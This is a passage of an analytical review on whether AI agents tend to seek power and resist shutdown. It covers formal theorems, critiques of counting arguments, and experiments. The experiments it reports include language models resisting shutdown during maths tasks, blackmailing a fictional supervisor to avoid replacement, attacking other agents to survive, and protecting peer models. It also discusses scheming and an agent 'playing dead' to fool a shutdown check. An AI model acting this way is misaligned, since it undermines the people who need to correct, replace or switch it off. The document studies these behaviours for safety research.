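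A simpler auxiliary reward, a random projection of the image onto one number, did clearly worse on some tasks. On the first it led to as many side effects as a standard learning algorithm with no penalty, and on the fourth it brought no improvement, but on the task with random new cells it cut side effects by 48%. Turner and colleagues also tried two, four and eight auxiliary rewards. The results for four and eight surprised them, because in the small gridworlds additional rewards had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, the kind of auxiliary reward mattered at least as much as the number. The network had learned the best one from the environment, so it wasn't drawn from a symmetric family.

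They attribute the success of a single reward to optimal values being heavily correlated across reward functions. That would fit the convergence thesis, but they also suspect that the penalty may simply have helped the agent learn its task.

A related method, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), rewards an agent for remaining able to complete tasks it might get later. This gives even an agent built to be careful a reason to interfere when somebody else is about to do something irreversible, because that would make some of these tasks impossible. Agents with random goals keep their options open for the same reason. Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive to interfere by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. They prove that this works in deterministic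 environments.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes avoiding side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after it has started acting. Until then, the AI does best to maximize its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Deciding which objectives are plausible again means choosing a distribution, and here the designer chooses it deliberately.

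### Designed priors in zero-shot learning

Training a separate agent for every sampled reward function quickly becomes impractical. At the 5 million steps per agent used for most tasks in SafeLife, 738 reward functions would take about 3.7 billion steps. Zero-shot reinforcement learning, which Ollivier works on, could reduce this total because a single trained agent can immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) calls such an agent a behavioural foundation model.

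Most of these methods describe a reward function as a weighted sum of learned features of the state and sample the weights at random during training. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that if a new reward function is such a sum, ordinary least squares recovers its weights exactly, and the resulting policy is optimal for that reward function. Other reward functions can only be approximated. If the features didn't distinguish shutdown from some room, every sampled reward function would give the two the same reward.

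Sampling weights can also introduce an unstated assumption about goals. Ollivier proves that fitting weights in the standard way and then optimizing the fitted reward is the best approach, on average, if every state's true reward is independent and normally distributed, so the method implicitly uses the independent family. There is also a continuum between the goal-reaching and independent families. A reward at a single random state is a goal-reaching task, but if we place normally distributed rewards at more and more random states and scale them down accordingly, the distribution approaches the independent one.

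In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) explicitly chose their distribution of reward functions, rejecting completely random ones because a network can't compress them into a useful summary. A third of their training functions rewarded the agent for reaching a particular state, a third were random linear functions of the state, and a third were small neural networks with random weights. Agents trained on this mixture could steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze and operate a robot arm in a kitchen, and they matched or outperformed earlier methods.

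This mixture is natural in the sense used here because the researchers chose it to cover tasks that people might set, without considering survival or resources. That makes it a good candidate for testing instrumental convergence. The benchmarks weren't built for this, but one could add an off switch to the maze, draw a few thousand rewards from the mixture and count how often the agent avoids the switch.

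The result would still depend on how the experimenter describes the off switch. Suppose there are ten end states in a row, one of which is shutdown. Half the reward functions reward reaching a random one of the ten. The other half are linear in position along the row and equally likely to increase in either direction, so each favours one end. If shutdown is at an end, it is optimal for 10% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 30% overall. If it is in the middle, it is optimal for 10% and 0%, or 5% overall. With independent rewards, it would be optimal for 10% regardless of its position.

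The quality of the policies matters as well. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one leading method reached about 80% of the performance of agents trained fully on each task. Suppose that in the fork with nine rooms an agent can get only 80% of the best room's reward but all of shutdown's. Shutting down is then the better choice for 28% of the sampled reward functions instead of 10%. Such errors could also favour survival, if the agent is worse at finding the off switch than at wandering about. An experimenter could measure them by solving a small version of the environment exactly and comparing the optimal policies with the learned ones.

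*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) points out another limitation of current methods, which need a list of states and their rewards before they can choose a policy. This is no obstacle in a sampling experiment, because the experimenter draws the reward function and can compute as many entries as needed. But when the reward comes from a user's reactions, the agent has to explore to find out what the reward is. This gives it a further reason to delay shutdown, since it can't learn about its goal once it is off.

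## From a reward function to a trained agent

The theorems and sampling experiments so far go directly from a reward function to the best possible behaviour under it. Developers can't do that, so they choose a reward function and train a neural network, which may behave quite differently from an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal to learned policies for future work.

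### Why a trained network may not match its reward function

Training is imperfect, and a critic told Turner that results about optimal policies therefore reveal little about agents that are merely good at things. The critic argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner disagreed at the time, saying that a capable agent could see many of the same advantages in remaining switched on as an optimal one would.

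Even a very good training process need not give the network the reward function as its goal. In a common family of methods called policy gradients, the training step after an agent takes action a in state s is roughly

change in the weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses a, and the advantage measures how much better things went than expected. The reward determines how strongly each step pushes the network towards repeating an action. Nothing in the formula gives the network a wish for reward. If an agent never had a chance to disable its off switch in training, no step directly strengthened that behaviour, even if the reward function makes it optimal.

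The agent might still disable the switch later if it had learned a goal and could plan. Some people also object that the formula describes only one class of algorithms. They argue that a system could work out what earns reward and aim for it if it plans with a model of the world and knows enough about its own training.

Finally, designers choose rewards on purpose. Someone who wants an agent to stop at step 436 of a million-step task can reward it for stopping there, even though it could have stopped at any of 999,999 other steps.

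### The retargetability theorem

Turner and Tadepalli deal with imperfect training by removing optimality from the theorem. They consider any process that takes a setting θ and leads to outcomes in a set A with probability f(A | θ) and to outcomes in a set B with probability f(B | θ). The setting could be a utility function, a reward function or just a number on a dial. The process is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a swap φ such that

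whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), it is also true that f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

The stronger version needs n such swaps for each orbit. Every swapped setting must be one that the theorem's user allows, and two different swaps must never turn A-favouring settings into the same B-favouring one. Then, by the same count as for optimal policies, every orbit has at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. Unlike the proof for optimal policies, this one does not use any facts about how the process gets from θ to an outcome.

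The simplified Pac-Man with a ghost, a cherry and an apple shows how widely this applies. The outcomes again have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the table gives the agent's chance of choosing the ghost. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a temperature of 1 chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the outcome's utility, so it usually but not always takes the best one. A satisficer chooses at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3.

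| Decision rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ignore utilities and pick at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every row adds up to 1, apart from rounding, so the average chance of dying is one in three under each rule. This is because the agent has to choose one of the outcomes, and the ghost gets each of the three utilities equally often as they are swapped among the outcomes. If a rule depends only on the utilities and not on which outcome has them, no outcome can be more likely than another on average.

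Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-fold result for all these rules, for an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best, and for a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options. More generally, the result covers any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. So making an agent less thorough doesn't remove the tendency, although it can weaken it. For example, the satisficer is strictly more likely to survive than to die in only two of the six assignments, and the other four are ties.

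The bottom row is a reason to be careful with the word "seek". An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time because two of them require survival, so it satisfies the theorem without having any goals.

### What has to vary, and who varies it

The theorem applies only if adjusting θ can change the outcome. An agent that goes to the ghost for every value of θ isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

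It also matters how many settings lead to each outcome. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 that dies at 1 and survives at every other number. This agent is retargetable towards survival, but one with five settings for death and one for survival would be retargetable towards death. With utility functions, the symmetry between outcomes determines which outcome more settings favour, but with network weights or written instructions, somebody would have to check.

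In this account, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. The designer retargets the process by changing the reward function. A finished network has fixed weights, so the theorem applies to it only as one of the networks its designers might have produced. If the designers of a Pac-Man agent would never consider a reward function that favoured the ghost, their choice explains the agent's survival, and there is no need to count reward functions.

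For systems that take their task from a user, we could treat the user's instruction as the setting. The theorem would then require that, for every plausible instruction that leads to A, there are n plausible instructions that lead to B. It isn't obvious that ordinary requests meet this condition, because a system can carry out most of them without surviving longer or acquiring anything.

### Learned policies in Montezuma's Revenge

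Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects items. Suppose the agent's reward depends only on the screen it sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, so an agent that can reach whichever screen has the highest reward will leave the room under most reward functions.

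Real training can't search through every possible screen. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards it is given, so it isn't retargetable in this sense.

They then consider a learner that can also explore three nearby rooms, and a reward that adds a fixed positive amount for each item it ends up holding. If the learner stays, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it leaves, it can finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. Suppose it stays and settles for the key because keys are worth more than swords. Swapping the two values then makes it leave to fetch the sword. A perfect player would leave even without the swap, since a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key. In this example, the main reason to leave is that the items have positive value, and the swap matters only for a learner that settles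 for less than it could get.

Their broader suggestion is that better training methods will be more retargetable, because they can find more of what is available. The fork with shutdown and nine rooms shows the effect in numbers. Suppose the agent always discovers shutdown during training, discovers each room independently with probability q, and afterwards goes to the best place it has found. With independent continuous rewards, it chooses shutdown with probability

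(1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / (10q).

This is 65% when q is 0.1, 20% when q is 0.5 and 10% when q is 1. Poor exploration can therefore hide a tendency that appears as training improves. Turner and Tadepalli similarly argued in 2022 that the agents of the time were safe to train because they couldn't yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

They name three situations in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying:

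- The AI shares our interests, like a mapping robot that we would want to protect itself from being switched off.
- Its decisions aren't retargetable.
- They are retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes.

They also call the link from rewards to a network's internal goals speculative. They expect different rewards to instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities.

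### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, model the agent's learned goal directly. They assume that training gives the agent its own reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal.

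One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same actions. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation is usually called goal misgeneralization.

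The theorem concerns a new state in which one action is certain to lead to shutdown. During training, the agent never visited this state or any state reachable from it, including the shutdown state. Swapping rewards among these states therefore doesn't affect the rewards the agent received in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the swapped reward function is still in the compatible set.

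They assume that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, on entering it. It can collect the reward for a *recurrent* state, one that it can keep returning to, again and again. Let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to such a state. If V is above 1 and shutdown is optimal, then

R(shutdown) ≥ V · R(recurrent state) > R(recurrent state).

After the two rewards are swapped, the recurrent state is worth V · R(shutdown). That is more than shutdown was worth before the swap, and therefore more than shutdown is worth now, so the agent no longer shuts down. If n recurrent states meet the condition on V, there are n different swaps, and by the retargetability theorem at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

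More states qualify if the agent is far-sighted. With γ = 0.9, a room where the agent can stay forever has a V above 1 if it is at most 22 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. The random choice matters most for turning the count into a prediction. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount rate, and a new situation so different that the agent can't get back to anything it saw in training.

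### A small case

Suppose an agent trains in a level with a coin and a blank wall, and training fully determines its goal there, with a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall. Its developers then start it in a separate level where it can shut down or enter one of four rooms and stay. Training did not constrain the rewards of these five states.

If the agent's goal gives a reward of 1 to one of the five states and 0 to the rest, it shuts down in one case out of five. That is exactly the theorem's bound. If the five rewards are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward. Shutdown is then optimal only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best room, which has probability

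(1/10)⁴ · 1/5 = 1 in 50,000.

If shutdown gave its reward at every step, as it did in the fork, the probability would be 1 in 5. So nearly all the difference comes from the assumption that shutdown gives its reward only once. This assumption suits a goal such as "press the button" but not a goal such as "be switched off for as long as possible".

Now suppose the training level also had a red light, the agent always shut down when the light came on, and the new level has a red light too. A goal that favours shutdown at every red light fits the training data, and so does a goal that favours it only at red lights in the old level. If nine training runs in ten produce the broader goal, the agent shuts down in the new level at least 90% of the time. The compatible set is the same as before, but the chance that training picks each member has changed.

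The levels also have to be separate in the other direction. Suppose a door leads from the training level to the new one, and in training the agent always ignored it and went to the coin. Let the coin be worth 0.5 per step, shutdown 0.9 once, and the best room 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.9, going to the coin is worth 4.5 and is optimal. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and the room, going through the door to the room is worth more than 7. An agent with the swapped goal would have used the door in training, so that goal is incompatible with the training data. A goal stays compatible after the swap only if the agent couldn't reach the new states in training or would have had no reason to go there even with the swapped goal.

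### When willingness to shut down is stable

The theorem by Krakovna and Kramar assumes a large change between training and deployment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, consider small changes, asking whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment also does so in a similar one.

They first consider agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. They call an environment safe, with a time limit N and a tolerance ε, if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a designated set of safe states in at most N steps on average. The agent can't leave these states, of which shutdown is the obvious example. To compare environments, they use a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads on to states that are themselves close. The distance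 between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + (1 − c) · W(next states from s, next states from t)],

where c is a weight between 0 and 1 and W is the cost of turning one distribution of next states into the other, measured by the same distance d.

By the theorem, a sufficiently small change to the environment preserves safety. In the changed environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. This guarantee requires the safe states to be clearly separate from all others. Otherwise, an arbitrarily small change can remove it.

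The counterexample involves "playing dead". The changed environment has a state like shutdown, except that the agent can leave it with a tiny probability δ at each step. If δ is 0.001, an agent trying to leave would seem to be shut down for about a thousand steps and then resume work. Gunter and colleagues compare this with digital organisms that played dead in experiments on computational evolution.

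In their construction, every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this hibernation state instead. No agent could really shut down there, so the failure is partly in the off switch. In practice, the result still matters because a test that only checks whether a system looks switched off can't distinguish hibernation from shutdown.

The analysis also covers a fixed policy such as a language model. The states are the model's internal representations of its input, plus facts about the world that it can't see, and the actions are the pieces of text it may produce. The model's output changes smoothly with its input, so a small change in input can reduce its probability of shutting down by only a limited amount. This result requires no assumption about goals, so it suits existing systems much better.

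Small changes can add up, though. Suppose new wording shifts the probabilities of the model's next output by at most 0.1 percentage points at every step. Over 50 steps, the chance of shutting down changes by at most 5 points. Over 1,000 steps, this simple bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules anything out. The bound that Gunter and colleagues prove accounts for how quickly the policy settles into a final state, but they warn that it may still allow only changes too small to be useful.

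Their definition of safety is also weak. An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it eventually shuts down. Adding a 1-in-1,000 chance of shutdown to every step would make any environment safe under this definition, with N = 1,000, but it wouldn't be a real solution.

The two papers don't conflict. Testing an agent shows how it behaves in situations close to the tests, but the guarantee stops holding as situations become less familiar. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem covers situations where testing has given us no information, and it uses a random draw in place of what's missing.

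### Swaps are not probabilities

The objection Thorstad illustrated with the old lady crossing the street also applies to that random draw. He calls swaps "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. To predict anything from the count, we'd have to think that an agent with shutdown-seeking values got them by luck, and that slightly different training could easily have given it one of the rearrangements. The theorems don't model how an agent acquires its values, so we can't use them to check whether this is true.

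Selection during training can offset the larger number of goals that favour staying on. Suppose every goal that favours shutdown has n swapped partners that favour staying on, no other goals matter, and training is L times as likely to produce a shutdown-favouring goal as any one of its partners. The odds in favour of staying on are then n/L to 1. With a million partners, the odds are even if L is a million, which is about 2²⁰. Evidence equivalent to about twenty yes-or-no answers would therefore be enough to offset the million partners, and training data contain far more information than that.

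But the information has to be relevant to whether the agent would accept shutdown. A billion examples of an agent picking up coins may not distinguish an agent that would from one that wouldn't, in which case L could be close to 1 or below it.

Thorstad also doubts that goals misgeneralize badly enough to cause a catastrophe. He mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and destroyed the forest elsewhere. Both systems were very simple, and Thorstad expects broader training to leave less room for such mistakes. He also notes that a language model can easily explain why hoarding keys misses the point.

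When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everybody tumours for research. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own, because a system can know what people want without being motivated by it.

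### The analogy with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope attack a related argument about scheming, where an AI behaves well in training to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had pointed out that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, while a model that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific one. According to the argument, more of the possible models that score well in training are therefore schemers, so we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal.

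Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, far more fail on everything else than generalize. By the same reasoning, neural networks should memorize their training data and learn nothing useful.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so a function chosen at random from those that fit all 992 problems would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any other given problem right. But networks trained this way do generalize to new problems.

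Networks can represent functions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though the ones in these experiments often had weights close to those of networks that generalize well.

They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. We could give any event a 50% chance by listing only "it happens" and "it doesn't". The same problem arose for states when the unread blog removed the tendency to avoid shutdown.

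*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also questions whether a network has a goal that we could swap for another. Belrose and Pope think that a network more likely learns many habits that depend on context, and that a goal is our summary of them. This differs from the view, found in some arguments, that a mind has a "goal slot" attached to a general engine for achieving whatever is in it.

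Even an explicit objective may not work like a goal. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched an enormous number of plans, they expect it would find strange ones that exploit flaws in the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but not a plan to blackmail the hospital. Their prediction is plausible for a system that chooses among plans resembling past hospital plans. It is less reassuring for a system trained to complete long tasks by whatever steps work, because that training directly rewards behaviour that is well described as pursuing a goal.

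### Replies to the analogy

One reply is that overfitting was a real problem until researchers found ways around it. Someone who predicted overfitting before then would have been right to worry, and we may be at that earlier stage with scheming. This is a fair warning against judging by hindsight, but it gives no reason to trust the count.

In another reply, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said that his own arguments were about the settings of a network's weights. Some evidence suggests that training finds a function with a probability close to the share of weight settings that implement it, so counting settings would be a better measure. The share that would produce a scheming network is worth researching, but there is no estimate of it, and Turner answered that nobody understands the settings well enough to give one.

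Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that an equally hazy argument would have predicted overfitting. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, such arguments hold "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. The success of ordinary training is some reason to expect it, and people disagree about how widely that reason applies.

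### Turner's later view

Turner now agrees with much of this criticism of the theorems. He has listed both of his papers on power-seeking as examples of irrelevant counting arguments, and says he wasted thousands of hours on them because he mistakenly thought of reward as something agents try to maximize. He has also said he was wrong to dismiss the critic who told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided.

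He hasn't withdrawn the mathematics. He finds the theorems interesting as results about agents that plan using their own utility function, defined over their own model of the world. He regards the paper on retargetability as the more useful of the two papers because it could apply to realistic agents and training processes. On this reading, the theorems apply once a system makes decisions by comparing outcomes it cares about. They don't establish whether training will produce such a system or what it will care about.

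Turner says there is no good evidence that language models will start scheming just because developers scale them up and train them lightly on human feedback. But he still worries about people deliberately turning models into agents and giving them large projects to carry out.

### What the training data leave open

Defenders of Krakovna and Kramar can keep the set of reward functions compatible with training but drop the assumption that the agent's reward function is drawn from it at random. Training data constrain what an agent does in the situations they cover. In other situations, many behaviours fit the data equally well, so something other than the data must determine which one the agent adopts.

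The addition example doesn't answer this, because the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems and followed the same rule. CoinRun is a closer comparison, because the agent pursued the wrong thing when the coin was moved. It still ran and jumped competently, so it hadn't overfitted in the ordinary sense. Belrose and Pope point to other evidence that good performance in training usually carries over to test data that look fairly different. But average test performance can be high even if the agent fails in the few cases where two goals require different actions.

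The CoinRun result is also evidence against treating an agent's learned goal as a random draw from the reward functions that fit its training. Infinitely many reward functions fit that agent's training, and it behaved according to one of the two that a person would think of first. Training seems to strongly favour some ways of extending past behaviour over others. If a developer trains a system to accept shutdown in many varied situations, it may well learn to accept shutdown in new ones too.

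That preference could also favour power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with a misaligned goal and a good understanding of its situation would behave well during training because it expected penalties for behaving badly. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goal behind it. This argument describes a mechanism and doesn't rely on counting. But it assumes that the agent already has a far-reaching misaligned goal and can tell training from deployment, so it better explains how such a goal could persist than how it would arise.

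An unusual goal needn't be dangerous. *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* compares AI motivations with image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike their training data. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down opportunities for power if they have strange drives.

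Tarsney warns that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals. But we need such assumptions to learn about the trained agents that developers actually build. Developers can add shutdown requests to the training data, but it is much harder to add a convincing case in which the agent could get away with refusing and had a great deal to gain by it. We have to test networks to find out how they generalize from their training to that case.

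## Tests of language models given different goals

An experimenter can give a language model a goal in a sentence, then change only that sentence to test a different goal. Most other agents would need a new training run for each goal. Several groups have tested whether language models resist shutdown or take resources while working on an assigned task. How often the models did so ranged from never to nearly always, depending on the model and the scenario.

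### What a relevant test would look like

To test the convergence thesis, experimenters need many ordinary goals from a family they specify in advance, such as a random sample of the jobs people give to AI agents. Each goal should come with the same opportunity, such as a chance to stay switched on or to use another team's computing budget. Each should also have a control version in which taking the opportunity doesn't help the goal. For example, an agent translating a book might face shutdown halfway through, and in the control version another system would finish the translation equally well.

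The test needs control runs in which shutdown wouldn't stop the work, because a model may resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to its goal. Suppose models resist in 12% of runs when shutdown would stop the work and in 9% when it wouldn't. Usefulness for the goal then accounts for only 3 of the 12 percentage points. We'd also want to measure this difference for each goal separately, because the thesis is about how many goals produce it, and even a thousand runs of one scenario cover only one goal.

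Four explanations for such behaviour come up repeatedly, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What should reduce the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from the assigned goal | Making survival or extra resources useless for the goal |
| Imitation of human or fictional text | Removing threats, villains and talk of death |
| A habit of finishing tasks, learned in training | Letting the model finish first |
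| Misread instructions | Saying clearly what the model should do and who is asking |

It is hard to tell whether an agent is acting from reasoning or habit, because finishing a task also leaves it no further reason to stay on. Cancelling the task can help distinguish the two, since an agent that works towards what the user wants should then stop, while one acting from habit might continue.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

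In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

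Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the shutdown instructions were ambiguous because the user had also told the models to finish the problems. When the researchers spelled out how to comply, the three models they tested stopped resisting shutdown, even after being told that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

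That last result is the closest these experiments come to a control. The resistance disappeared once survival no longer helped with the problems. This is evidence against a general drive to survive, but not against the convergence thesis, since Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only so that it can win more games.

The effect of clearer instructions is harder to interpret, because the rates alone fit two explanations. The models may have misunderstood which instruction took priority. Or they may have worked out that staying on would help them solve the problems, and firmer instructions outweighed this. In the second case, the resistance would be instrumental but easy to override.

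The experiment used only one goal. Thorstad adds that the models weren't doing anything harmful when they received the request, and that only one of the thirteen still had a serious problem when given clear instructions.

### Blackmail with and without a goal conflict

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models in more dramatic situations. In the best-known one, the model learns from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. These rates are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones from some of the same companies behave very differently.

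The researchers varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the model faced replacement. Either condition alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour. Most models still blackmailed the supervisor when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would share their aims.

The version in which the successor shares the model's goal works as a control, and the instrumental convergence thesis fails to predict its result. An agent that cares only about its goal should accept such a successor, as Bostrom's argument about copies implies. Some models doubted that the successor had the same goal, which would give them an instrumental reason for their behaviour. But reasoning from an assigned goal probably doesn't explain all of it.

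*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenarios made a harmful action the only way to preserve the model's goal. The models may just have been solving the problem they were given. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often in runs where it described the situation as real (55.1%) than in runs where it described it as a test (6.5%). We would expect the opposite if the model were only playing along with an obvious test, but the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

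Imitation is a better-supported explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the blackmail mainly to gaps in the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They argue that when the model had tools in an unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and imitated the AIs in the text it first learned from, including science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

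Further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. So text about AIs influences the model's behaviour. But the stories may also have given the model better values, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

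### Does reinforcement learning strengthen the tendency?

If rewarding models for results teaches them to pursue instrumental goals, more reinforcement learning should produce more of this behaviour. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests this with InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks in six groups, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. A second model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they also differ in size, data and safety training.

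*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoids this problem by running the benchmark on sixteen saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. The judge found instrumental reasoning in 25.0% of answers before preference training and 38.2% after it. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% in the final model.

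The peak is doubtful because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that stage. The first judge flagged 46% of them, so a second judge labelling at random would have agreed on 46% to 54%, depending on how many it flagged. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers, so the low rate at the end is more trustworthy. Answers also had a length limit, which may have cut off some of the reasoning of a model trained to think at length.

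The results count against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental behaviour. They provide little evidence about ordinary goals, because Alparslan and colleagues classed 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and 44 as presenting humans as an obstacle. The benchmark also has no versions in which the instrumental step would be useless, and it measures what a model writes rather than what the model does with tools.

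### Survival in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models in a grid world where agents use energy, collect more, and die when it runs out. The agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill one another for energy.

In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with little energy and none to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. When the prompt added that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7%. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the reported spread fits six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

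Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall as a sign that the attacks reflected a real survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the model could equally have been writing the kind of story the prompt invites, since the prompt mentions dying and killing and asks for the agent's thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that models pick up survival-oriented reasoning from human writing.

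The main difficulty in using these runs to test the convergence thesis is that most of the agents had no assigned goal. Survival can't be instrumental to a goal nobody has specified, so if anything the runs test whether agents pursue survival as a goal in itself.

A separate experiment did assign the agents a goal, which was to fetch treasure within twenty steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always followed the instruction. When the path crossed lethal poison, compliance fell to 33% for three of those seven and stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the agents that kept going covered only about half the distance they covered on the safe path, so they seem to have died before reaching the treasure. If so, turning back did not reduce the chance of getting the treasure, and the experiment measures obedience more than a trade-off between survival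 and a goal.

University of California researchers found that models act to prevent the shutdown of other models. According to Fortune (2026), they too suggested imitation as a possible explanation, in this case of human concern for others, and alternatively a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation would fit the instrumental convergence thesis well, since protecting another model need not help a model with its own task.

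### Office tasks with a shortcut

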